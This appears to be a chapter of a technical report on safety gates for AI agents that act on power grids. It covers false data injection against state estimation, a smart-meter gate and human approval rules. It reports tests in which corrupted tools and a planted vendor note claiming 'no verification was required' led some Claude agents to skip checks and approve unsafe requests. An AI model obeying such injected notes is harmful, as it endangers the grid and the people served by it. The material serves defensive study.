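### A second opinion from the same source

A utility might ask a second language model to check the first. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps on software tasks such as restarting a failed job or changing a database. Two checks had to approve each action. The first always used the same small model and data source, and the second varied.

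| Second check | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Giving the checker a different data source from the agent's cut unsafe approvals by about 41 percentage points, while giving it a different model cut them by about 11. The independent source helped much less when it was also out of date; a checker with both a different model and a different source then still approved 41.4 percent of the unsafe proposals. The advantage also disappeared in a separate test on financial tables, where one of the small models rejected every answer, because an independent source helps only if the checker can interpret it.

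Language models may treat agreement as proof. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested models that investigate cyberattacks using software tools, some of which were corrupted. When the models accepted a false result, 95 percent of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. An attacker who corrupts several tools in the same way controls that number. A false value is also easier to miss than a broken tool. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91 percent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent.

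*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) reports the same weakness in tests of checks on a chain of three programs, run on a simulated rural grid. The first program forecasts load and solar output, the second estimates voltages, and the third, a very small language model, decides what batteries and solar plants should do. One check ran a power flow with the forecaster's own figures, so it could not find errors in them. Another compared the forecast with those of five separately trained models, but it caught only 19.4 percent of the forecaster's ordinary load errors, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors.

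When Bahi and Masrur planted faults in the forecaster or the voltage estimator, only three of the 257 episodes led to an unsafe action. Wrong data changes a decision mainly when the grid is close to a limit, but an attacker can choose to act at such a moment.

### How operators catch bad measurements

Control rooms don't accept measurements blindly. Once the state estimator has found its best fit to the readings, a test called bad-data detection examines how good that fit is. A common version calculates

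r = minₓ Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter would show if the grid were in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's usual error. The differences between the readings and the best fit are called residuals. If r is larger than ordinary meter error would explain, the software raises an alarm.

The three-bus network shows what this test can and cannot detect. Suppose each line has one meter, all the meters are equally accurate, and the load is 150 MW.

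| Readings on lines 1–3, 1–2 and 2–3 | Load that fits best | Difference between each reading and the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 50 and 50 MW (all correct) | 150 MW | 0 |
| 70, 50 and 50 MW (one wrong) | 120 MW | 10 MW |
| 70, 35 and 35 MW (all wrong) | 105 MW | 0 |

A single wrong reading contradicts the other two, so no load fits all three, but the test raises no alarm if all three readings are wrong and exactly consistent with a load of 105 MW. A gate that used this estimate would predict that opening line 1–3 puts 105 MW on the remaining path, which is within the 120 MW rating, when the real flow would be 150 MW.

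False data injection means deliberately falsifying measurements to mislead the state estimate. Using the DC approximation, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows the network and controls suitable meters can shift the estimate without increasing the residuals. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that this is also possible under the full alternating-current equations. Residual tests measure how far the readings are from the set of physically possible readings, so they can't distinguish true readings from false ones that are also physically possible. Adjusting the alarm threshold doesn't change this.

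Such an attack is hard to carry out on a transmission grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer version of their paper with the same title, point out that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with daily maintenance, and must alter readings from well-protected sites. Experienced operators may also notice something odd. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021) found that published attacks did not easily cause immediate overloads in a simulation that included real-time contingency analysis, because that analysis makes operators more cautious. Even a more sophisticated attack caused violations only after another piece of equipment failed.

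Utilities can also protect selected meters. *Security and Robustness Evaluation and Enhancement of Power System Applications*, from the US grid-security research project TCIPG, reports that in the DC model, protecting a basic set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect one class of false data. A basic set contains just enough readings to determine the state of the grid.

Local distribution grids are more exposed because they have few meters of their own. Much of the information about rooftop solar comes from the solar units, through cloud services that equipment vendors or other companies run. Xia cites a 2025 report by the security company Forescout that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in three major vendors' cloud platforms and inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. With so few other readings, there is little to check a solar unit's false report against.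 In Xia's estimator, typically only about 1 percent of an error in a unit's reported power appeared in that reading's residual.

### A feeder with a hidden true state

To test how gates behave on false data, Xia simulated two versions of one distribution grid. One is the "true" grid, a modified IEEE 123-bus feeder with 26 solar systems that can produce 8.13 MW in total. The other is the operator's twin, which works only from measurements, forecasts and records. The gates and agents can consult the twin but not the true grid, and a separate program uses the true grid to score their decisions. Rafy's main TwinGridShield test did not separate the two in this way.

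When solar panels send more power into a local line than nearby customers use, the voltage near the panels rises. The upper limit in the study is 1.05 times the nominal voltage. The operator keeps the voltage below this limit by capping how much power some units may export. Each request is to raise the caps for two to five units.

Xia generated 1,654 cases, all close to the limit. Safe requests would bring the highest true voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495, and unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065. The cases are deliberately hard, so the test would overstate the error rates on a feeder whose voltage usually stays well below the limit.

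The simulated attacker controls all the data from the solar cloud service and knows the operator's model, but can't alter SCADA measurements or smart meters. The ordinary gate, which included bad-data detection, approved 95 percent of 147 unsafe requests under attack, though it would have refused 99 percent of them otherwise. In the main version of the attack, the detector's test statistic typically rose by 0.9, and a rise of about 30 was needed to set off the alarm.

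### Checking the claim with another meter

Xia's alternative gate first applies all the ordinary checks. It then takes voltage readings from four smart meters at customers' connections and repeats the safety calculation with them. At each chosen point j, the request must satisfy

yⱼ + Δvⱼ ≤ 1.05

where yⱼ is the meter reading and Δvⱼ is the rise that the twin predicts from the request.

Suppose the state estimate puts the voltage at a solar unit at 1.038 and the twin predicts a rise of 0.010. The ordinary gate adds them, gets 1.048 and approves. If a smart meter at the same point reads 1.046, the sum becomes 1.056 and the new gate refuses. The two calculations differ only in the source of the starting voltage.

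Raising an alarm when the meter and the estimate differ works poorly near a limit, because a small bias can change the decision. If the estimate is 1.039 and the meter reads 1.042, the difference of 0.003 is within the meter's ordinary error and triggers no alarm. Adding the predicted rise of 0.010 gives 1.049 with the estimate and 1.052 with the meter, which are on opposite sides of the limit. An attacker therefore needs to hide only a few thousandths, at the few points where that would change the decision.

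Xia's gate reads the meters at the points where the request should raise the voltage most. If it instead chose the points with the highest estimated voltage, false data could cause it to miss the place where the voltage is actually too high. When a test version ranked points by estimated voltage, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2 to 15 percent.

The last check is a trial step that tests the twin's predicted voltage rise. The gate releases a quarter or half of the request and measures the change. Suppose a meter reads 1.036 and the twin predicts that the full request will raise the voltage by 0.010, to 1.046. Half the request should then add 0.005. If it instead raises the reading to 1.046, the true effect is twice the prediction, and the full request would bring the voltage to 1.056. A constant meter error doesn't affect the measured change because it cancels out between the two readings.

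The table compares the gates under the attack on the solar cloud. For each case and gate, Xia counted the most successful of three versions of the attack.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
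| Second reading from the solar cloud, compared with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters in place of the estimate | 3.2% | 21% |
| Smart meters in place of the estimate, plus a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The full version let 3.1 percent through, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 7.3 percent. It approved none of the 35 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percent. Querying the solar cloud again barely helped because the attacker repeated the false values. The trial step added almost no protection against this attack because the false measurements barely changed the predicted rise.

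The drawback is that the gate refused 22 percent of safe requests, most of them very near the limit. Without the trial step, it refused 56 percent of safe requests within 0.25 percent of the limit, but only 1 percent of those between 0.75 and 1 percent away. A utility could use the extra check only for requests that the twin predicts will end near the limit. But an attacker who can make a dangerous request appear to end well within the limit could then avoid the check, so the cutoff would have to allow for that.

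### Why the estimator wastes good readings

Engineers would normally put four extra meter readings into the state estimator, which already combines all the other data. Xia tried this and compared it with the direct check, adjusting both methods to refuse about the same share of safe requests. With settings meant to refuse 10 percent of safe requests, the estimator approved 31.9 percent of unsafe requests under attack, and the direct check approved 8.4 percent. Both figures are from a version without the trial step. The direct check approved more unsafe requests here than in the main table because it was loosened to refuse fewer safe ones.

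The estimator weighs the four honest readings alongside many false ones, so the honest readings typically removed only 16 percent of the voltage shift that the attack had caused at those meters. In the direct check, a single honest reading can override the estimate.

When the estimator gave much less weight to all solar-cloud data, it approved 10.4 percent of unsafe requests, a rate statistically hard to distinguish from the direct check's. But the utility would have to know in advance which source to distrust. In another test, the attacker controlled data only from the units making the request, and the reweighted estimator's approval rate for unsafe requests was about 8 percentage points lower than the direct check's. Estimation therefore remains useful if most of the data are sound.

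### An attacker who knows the gate

Xia also let the simulated attacker choose from 18 candidate attacks with full knowledge of the gate's rules and settings. The gate with smart meters and a trial step approved 87 percent of the 143 unsafe requests in new cases.

The weak point was the predicted voltage rise, which the twin calculated partly from the solar units' reports of their own output. The attacker controlled those reports, so the gate added a false number to the meter's correct starting voltage. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the caps that the operator had set, which the utility knows without querying the solar cloud. The correction hardly changed the predictions when the data were clean.

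After the correction, the most effective attacks got 20 percent of unsafe requests through the gate. The estimator with the extra meters approved 78 percent under attacks adapted to it, and the version that gave solar data less weight approved 36 percent. Most of the unsafe requests that the corrected gate approved would have exceeded the limit only slightly. It approved 1.7 percent of the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percent, averaged over repeated simulations of meter error.

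For a utility that expects a determined attacker, 20 percent is a better guide than 3.1 percent. It isn't an upper limit, because the attacker searched only a fixed list and another kind of attack might do better. The designer found a serious hole in the first version only by attacking it, which is a good reason for someone else to attack the second.

### When the records are wrong

A wrong record can cause the gate to make a wrong decision even without an attacker. Distribution lines usually carry power on three separate wires, called phases, and a home's solar unit often connects to just one. If the records list the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. The smart meter beside the unit may carry the same wrong label, in which case the gate assigns an accurate reading to the wrong phase.

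Xia tested six kinds of mistake in records and settings. The table shows the four that the bad-data test often missed.

| Error | Unsafe requests approved by the ordinary gate | By the gate with smart meters and a trial step |
|---|---|---|
| Solar unit listed on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Local line's impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| Automatic voltage control recorded as on but switched off | 12% | 3% |
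| Voltage regulator's position misreported | 14% | 1% |

Impedance is the line's total opposition to alternating current. The trial step helps here because it measures how the real feeder responds. With phase errors, the meters alone reduced unsafe approvals to 28 percent, and the trial step alone reduced them to 21 percent. The trial step still missed cases where a quarter of the request produced a change too small to distinguish from meter noise. A larger step would make the error easier to see but could push the voltage over the limit.

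Bad-data detection caught the other two mistakes, a wrong switch position and a capacitor bank (which raises voltage) recorded as off when it was on. No gate with that test approved an unsafe request in either case. With the wrong switch position, though, the ordinary gate also refused every safe request, and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the record.

### What three Claude models did

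Xia then had language-model agents make the decisions. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each received tools for running the estimator and the twin, reading smart meters, taking a trial step and submitting a decision. Each tool's output included the source of its data. The agents could approve a request, approve part of it, refuse it or pass it to a person.

The table shows how many unsafe requests left the voltage above the limit when there was no gate between the agent and the grid. The script in the first row relies on the estimate and the twin without checking them. The added note, supposedly from a company that manages solar units, said no verification was required.

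| Decision-maker | False data, 29 unsafe requests | False data with the note, 29 | Wrong phase labels, 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that trusts the estimate | 29 | 29 | 13 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents read smart meters in 89 to 100 percent of episodes without being told to. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced the request, refused it or passed it to a person. Xia had expected them to fail like the ordinary gate, since they had the same estimate and twin. The agents also avoided violations under a subtler attack on the same 29 requests.

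The note weakened this habit in two of the models. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meter. Sonnet read twelve meters before its unsafe approval, but all were at the solar units making the request, not where the twin had predicted the largest rise. Three failures are too few to rank the models, but they show that an agent's decision to check can depend on a sentence from an outsider.

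Written instructions did not reliably replace that decision. When the prompt described the checking procedure, violations with wrong phase labels fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. Chance could explain the changes for Haiku and Sonnet. A simple script that followed the same procedure exactly let six of the 23 unsafe requests through, because rules short enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

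When Xia applied the independent gate to the agents' decisions, the gate removed every violation the note had caused, but one unsafe request with a wrong phase label still got through. The gate only slightly reduced the solar power released because the agents were already cautious. In safe cases with clean data, they released only 68 to 76 percent of the solar power requested, compared with 96 percent for the trusting script with the same gate.

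The agents may have been careful partly because of how Xia built the tools, which label the source of each value and so make it easy to think of comparing values. Less capable models may also respond differently to good evidence. In a separate test by Zheng and colleagues, small models that received data from an independent source after making an unsafe proposal made another unsafe proposal 69.8 percent of the time.

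### Forcing an agent to use the checker

Another experiment gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent gate as a tool. In the voluntary version, they could submit a decision without using it. In the mandatory version, the simulated grid carried out an approval only if the gate had accepted those exact caps. Each model worked through 298 episodes in each version. Some episodes included the note about verification, and others had wrong phase labels.

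When using the checker was optional, Haiku used it in 93 percent of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it mandatory did not reduce violations, which went from 10 to 12 out of 164 unsafe requests for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet. Both increases could easily be due to chance.

Nearly all the violations came from requests that the checker had accepted. Most involved a wrong phase label and a trial step of only a quarter. In the phase-error cases, 44 of the 135 sets of caps that passed with a quarter step were unsafe, compared with 1 of the 119 that passed with a half step. The step size does not explain all of that difference, because the gate used the half step only when the readings left more room below the limit. But the result suggests that improving the trial step would help these agents more than a stricter rule about using it.

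The rule matters much more for an agent that doesn't check. A script that never called the checker caused 72 violations in the voluntary version and none in the mandatory version. But there it also released no solar power, because nothing it submitted had the required approval. A utility can't predict whether a new model or note will make an agent stop checking, so a mandatory check may be worth having even if it rarely changes the outcome.

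These trials used one family of models, and most comparisons in the first experiment rest on 23 or 29 unsafe requests. The attackers didn't adapt to the agents' checks, and a more persistent attacker might do better than one who leaves a single note.

### How independent is a smart meter?

Whether a second source counts as independent depends on the failure. Smart-meter readings can contradict false data from a compromised solar cloud, but they can't correct a phase label that the meter shares with the twin. If an attacker also controlled the smart-meter system, Xia's gate would lose its main protection. If the records are wrong but nobody has falsified the data, a second reading from the solar cloud is almost as informative as one from a smart meter.

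A voltage reading would not reveal the overstated line ratings in Rafy's test of TwinGridShield, because a meter measures what the line is doing, not how much it can safely carry. To find the error, a utility would have to inspect the equipment or compare its records with another reliable source. For each number in a safety check, engineers need to ask where it came from and who or what could have changed it.

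Xia's results come from a single-author preprint and one simulated feeder. All the near-limit requests occurred in the section of the feeder beyond one voltage regulator, and the simulated meters had simple random errors and no delays. The gate's percentages may therefore be quite different on another feeder. The advantage of a separate source is less likely to depend on these details, since Zheng and colleagues found it on unrelated tasks. However, it disappeared in their financial test.

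Smart-meter readings requested on demand take minutes to arrive, according to Xia, and the voltage can change in the meantime. In a database experiment by Zheng and colleagues, another program sometimes changed a record between the checks and the action. Every check that relied only on earlier readings allowed the same twelve unsafe actions, while one that locked the database until the action was complete allowed none. An operator can't keep the weather or customers' demand from changing, but can release the solar power in small stages and read the meters again after each one.

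## What do official rules require, and can human approval bear the weight?

Power companies already follow mandatory rules about who and what may connect to their control systems. Most of these rules predate language-model agents, so companies and regulators must work out how to apply them to agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a preliminary review, found only one formal framework devoted to agents, which Singapore released in January 2026. It found none from the European Union or the United States. Some official advice does cover agents, and much of it relies on a person to approve important actions.

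A rule may treat an agent that commands equipment very differently from one that only recommends actions or runs simulations. Most known grid agents do not command equipment, so a rule that covers only commands would not apply to them.

### Mandatory standards in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers mandatory reliability standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces in the United States. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the security of the bulk electric system, roughly the high-voltage grid and the larger power plants. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), any system with access to the bulk system's cyber assets must meet strict requirements for access control, change management and vulnerability assessment.

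These requirements depend on what a program can reach, whether or not it contains a language model. An agent that can open a transmission breaker clearly has access. An agent that recommends actions from live data may have it too, depending on how it receives the data. One that runs studies on an isolated copy of the grid model probably doesn't, although an operator may still act on a misleading study. Local distribution networks are mostly not part of the bulk system, so these standards may not cover an agent that manages rooftop solar and home batteries, even if it sends live commands.

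Change management may be the hardest requirement to meet. According to Mondaq, companies may struggle to comply if they update their models often or run them with little human oversight. In nuclear-plant tests by Lee and colleagues, the same safety advisor seemed to protect one model and failed to protect another, which shows why a new model is a significant change. A utility that runs a model on its own computers can choose when to replace it and test the replacement first, but a utility that rents a model from a vendor needs a contract for the same control.

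It is also unsettled whether a violation caused by an AI system's decision exposes a company to the same enforcement as one caused by a human decision. NERC can penalize unintentional violations, so a company would be unwise to assume that it could avoid a penalty by blaming its agent. Factors that affect the penalty include the company's compliance history, whether it reported the violation itself, and whether it had a compliance program.

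State regulators have done less. Mondaq reports that no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026. Arizona's commission had opened the only formal inquiry, asking electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. In most of those uses, software informs a decision that a person makes.

### Europe's high-risk class

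The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight. Mylonas and colleagues point out that this class includes safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply, and they cite the duties as one reason for the approval rule in their Greek system.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the first of the high-risk deadlines to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Utilities therefore cannot yet look to enforcement decisions to see how regulators will interpret the high-risk class.

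Much will depend on what counts as a safety component. An agent that opens breakers to relieve overloads probably counts, while one that drafts a study for a new power line ten years ahead probably doesn't. An agent that advises a control room is harder to classify. Operators can reject its advice, but if they depend on it to notice overloads, its failure could be as dangerous as a wrong command.

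Britain is outside the European Union, and its energy regulator, Ofgem, has issued guidance instead. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), now in its second edition, applies within the existing energy rules. It draws on an independent review of AI in the electricity networks, which called for clear accountability, proportionate assurance and effective oversight. A separate Ofgem consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, proposes good-practice guidance on how companies should check their AI systems.

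### Advice from nine security agencies

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means computers, such as SCADA systems, that monitor or control physical equipment. The document explicitly covers language models and agents, but it is voluntary.

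CISA uses a common model of industrial networks with levels from 0, for field devices, to 5, for business systems. It says simpler predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control network. CISA is describing usual practice here and does not ban language models at lower levels. An agent that runs grid studies on exported data would fit that practice.

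CISA suggests that companies use their existing process for approving changes when a system only makes recommendations. It is more cautious about systems that influence control directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It advises companies to limit active control by AI without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

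The practical meaning of that statement depends on the word "safety", which CISA uses to mean preventing physical harm to people or property. Opening a line on which a crew is about to work is a safety decision. Adjusting a generator by a few megawatts on a quiet day may not be, but the same adjustment could affect safety when a line is close to its limit. A company that let an agent make only "routine" changes would therefore need a rule based on the grid's condition as well as the type of command.

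Several of CISA's other recommendations would help even if an operator approved a bad proposal:

- The control network sends data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in.
- The company can return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails or its results fall below a set standard.
- Logs identify the AI system separately from human users and ordinary programs.
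- Contracts let the operator switch off AI features and require the vendor to report signs that the AI can give improper advice.
- Testing starts on equipment built for the purpose and moves to realistic systems, including real hardware, before live use.

Separate log entries would partly address the confused-deputy problem. After an incident, investigators could see that an agent had asked to open line 1–3, even though the command ran under the tool server's credential. They would still need a record of the documents the agent had read to find the work order that prompted the request.

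CISA concedes that current international technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems. It names a European baseline standard for AI security as a starting point but advises companies to check how well such standards apply to their own control environments.

### Frameworks that companies can adopt

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Companies can follow it voluntarily, or a law or contract can require it. It sets requirements for separate network zones and the connections between them. Under this approach, an agent is one more program in a zone, and the main concern is which other zones it can reach.

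The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), by the cybersecurity specialist Suhail Ahmad Rana, is a more specialized proposal. It lists 111 controls, meaning safeguards or procedures that a company can check, along with 11 risk domains, seven "lifecycle anchors" and mappings to five other frameworks. Rana presents it as the first framework of its kind for the bulk electric system and argues that no mandatory standard yet governs AI there. His second claim is accurate only for standards written for AI, because the CIP requirements apply to any program with the relevant access. The AAIGF-E has no legal force, and the number of controls is not evidence that they prevent accidents.

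Other organizations are developing ways to judge whether a system is ready for use. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) gives utilities and grid operators an AI readiness framework that starts from the possible consequences of failure. In August 2026, EPRI (2026), a research organization for the electricity industry, announced a joint project, SAFERai.power. Its more than 25 founding members, including utilities, regulators and technology companies, plan to define risk scenarios, levels of autonomy and guardrails, and to publish an open-source assessment tool. Defined levels of autonomy could help regulators treat a study assistant differently from an agent that controls breakers, but EPRI has not yet announced the levels.

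The table shows how the main texts seem to apply. CISA's text distinguishes passive from active AI systems, but the other three don't make this distinction, so their entries are partly interpretation.

| Text | Legal force | Agent that only simulates | Agent that recommends | Agent that commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's CIP standards | Mandatory for the bulk electric system | Probably outside, if isolated | Covered if it has access to the system's cyber assets | Covered on the bulk system |
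| EU AI Act, high-risk class | Law, with these duties due from December 2027 | Probably outside | Depends on whether it is a safety component | Probably covered if it performs a safety function |
| CISA's principles | Voluntary | Advice on data and testing | A person decides, through the existing change process | Limited, with a person in the loop |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Depends on its zone | Depends on its zone and connections | Falls under the rules for control-system zones |

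### The case for a human decision

Human approval fits the way control rooms already work. Mylonas and colleagues note that certified operators make switching and other decisions that change the grid's state. These operators know things that may not be in any database, such as that a field crew has phoned to say it is running late. They can also check with the person who wrote a work order, who may never have intended what the agent proposes.

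Human approval also makes someone accountable. If a named operator approves each command, investigators know whom to ask about it, and the operator has a reason to take care. This works only if the operator has a real chance to refuse. An operator given five seconds to review each proposal could be blamed for a bad command but would have little chance of stopping it.

Human approval takes little time when actions are rare. Suppose a utility takes ten lines out of service each week for maintenance, and an operator spends five minutes reviewing each proposal. The reviews take 50 minutes a week, while a wrong switching action could cut off power to a town. Utilities usually plan such work in advance, so the delay does no harm.

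A human approver can also stop a command that every software check has missed. For example, a consequence gate that relies on overstated line ratings would release a harmful command, but an operator who knew that a line had been running hot might stop it.

*A-CPES* (Zhang and Sun, 2026), which proposes a design for agents in energy systems, argues that companies must decide on authorization and accountability before an agent starts work. In this design, the agent calls the dispatch program and chooses which problem the program should solve, a choice that automation has so far left to people. The agent may also decide what to do when a problem has no solution, and turn a result into a sequence of switching orders. An operator who approves only the last step has therefore not approved the choices that led to it.

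### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The best-documented case of automation bias in a grid control room is the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was normal, although their alarm system had failed.

One blackout can't show how often such mistakes happen, since there was no comparison group. It also involved a missing warning rather than bad advice, whereas an operator who approves an agent's proposals has to notice when a specific, plausible recommendation is wrong. The blackout still gives reason to doubt that people will do this reliably.

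The Greek study and NRT-Bench don't provide that estimate either, because software played the human approver in both. They show that an agent can be made to wait for an answer, but not whether a person would give the right one.

Time pressure makes approval harder. Mylonas and colleagues cite control-room research that found measurable mental load when operators move between screens, choose data, run simulations and interpret the results. An assistant could take over some of that work, but each approval request adds more to read and may arrive when the operator is busiest.

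CISA warns that staff who depend on AI may overlook safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It also warns that false alarms distract staff and can cause further errors. CISA therefore asks companies to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real problems it finds.

That comparison can look bad even for a fairly accurate check. The full version of Xia's gate, which takes independent meter readings, refused 22 percent of safe requests close to the voltage limit. Suppose operators review 1,000 such requests and only ten are unsafe. Even if the gate refused all ten, it would also refuse about 218 of the 990 safe ones, which is roughly 22 wrong refusals for every correct one. An operator who can overrule the gate might start doing so out of habit. Most requests on a real feeder would not be so close to the limit, so the ratio could be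 much better, but a utility would have to measure it.

The opposite problem arises if an agent is nearly always right. An operator who has approved several hundred good proposals in a row has little practice in spotting a bad one. An attacker needs only one approval and can wait until the operator trusts the agent.

### What an operator needs to see

An approval is independent only if the operator can discover that the proposal is wrong. In the earlier maintenance example, the agent studied opening line 1–3 using an old load of 100 MW when the actual load was 150 MW. Its command, prediction and explanation would all agree, so reading them more carefully wouldn't reveal the error.

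The operator would need information from outside the agent's own reasoning, as the table shows.

| Information | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact command and equipment | The agent studied line 2–3 but proposes to open line 1–3 |
| The document behind the request and its author | An outsider's note led to the proposal |
| The source and time of each measurement | The load figure is from this morning |
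| Changes to limits or to the grid model | The agent raised a line's rating before its study |
| Results for the next outage as well as for the command | At 110 MW, nothing is overloaded but bus 3 has no spare path |
| A reading that neither the agent nor the gate used | Both relied on the same false data |
| The likely result of waiting | An overload is getting worse while the operator decides |

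Ordinary software should supply these items, because a misled model could leave out the most important one. The row on changed limits also addresses Zhang and Sun's point. If an agent decides which problem to solve, the operator has to see the problem as well as the answer.

The independent reading is the most valuable item when data are false. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors, such as voltage readings, and against what they can see or hear. In the example, the operator could phone the substation that serves bus 3 and learn that the load is 150 MW. The operator can then work out the flow on the remaining path without a computer, because that path must carry all 150 MW.

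Mental arithmetic is much less reliable on a large grid. The estimate in Anderson and colleagues' training example was about five points too high. An error of that size makes no difference when the overload is large, but it matters if the program predicts that a line will reach 98 percent of its rating, because an operator's estimate could fall on either side of the limit. Experience can help an operator catch a gross error, but catching a small one requires a second calculation with separately checked data.

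An explanation from the model is weaker evidence. CISA suggests that operators ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output. That documentation may expose a wrong assumption, but a model that has misread a work order can describe its plan clearly and still be wrong. CISA also calls it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

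### Minutes for a decision, seconds for the grid

Even a well-informed operator needs time. The events described earlier leave very different amounts of it.

| Situation | Time available | Is there time for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Power swing between Ontario and Michigan, 2003 | About 2 seconds until the flow reversed | No |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 24 seconds from the loss in Granada to separation from France and Morocco | No |
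| Severely overloaded line in Ohio, 2003 | 20 minutes until it tripped | Yes, if the operator knows of the overload |
| Restoring the N-1 margin after a failure | At most 30 minutes | Yes |
| Planned maintenance | Often days | Yes |

If an operator took two minutes to review a proposal, that alone would be five times as long as the Iberian grid took to separate.

Current agents are too slow for such events even without an approval step. Relays and automatic load shedding already respond to these events without human approval at the time. Engineers design and test the settings beforehand, so a person has in effect already approved the response. An agent could help engineers study those settings, with weeks for review, and leave the emergency action to the relays.

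Approval also becomes impractical when commands are frequent. Suppose an agent adjusts a group of home batteries every five minutes and needs approval each time. That makes 288 approvals a day, which would take almost five hours at one minute each. An operator with other duties would probably start approving them without reading them.

For this kind of work, an operator could approve limits rather than individual commands. The approval might let the group change its total output by no more than 2 MW in five minutes, and only while local voltages stay within a narrow range. Software outside the model would enforce those limits and refer anything else to the operator. CISA similarly recommends using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger a human decision. The operator would then make a few careful decisions, but a mistake in one could affect hundreds of commands.

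The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. The agent can wait during planned maintenance, but waiting may be the more dangerous choice during an overload, so an unanswered request needs a deadline, just as a stalling agent does. Staff need regular practice working without the agent, or the return to manual control will fail when they need it.

A utility can test its human approvers as well as its agents. In a training simulator, it could mix known bad proposals with good ones, vary the time allowed and the information on the screen, and count how many bad ones the operators approve. The Stormbreaker testbed already supports similar controlled changes to an agent's prompt and tools. The test would need a fairly large number of bad proposals, because even if operators caught all 30 in a trial, their true failure rate could still be around one in ten.
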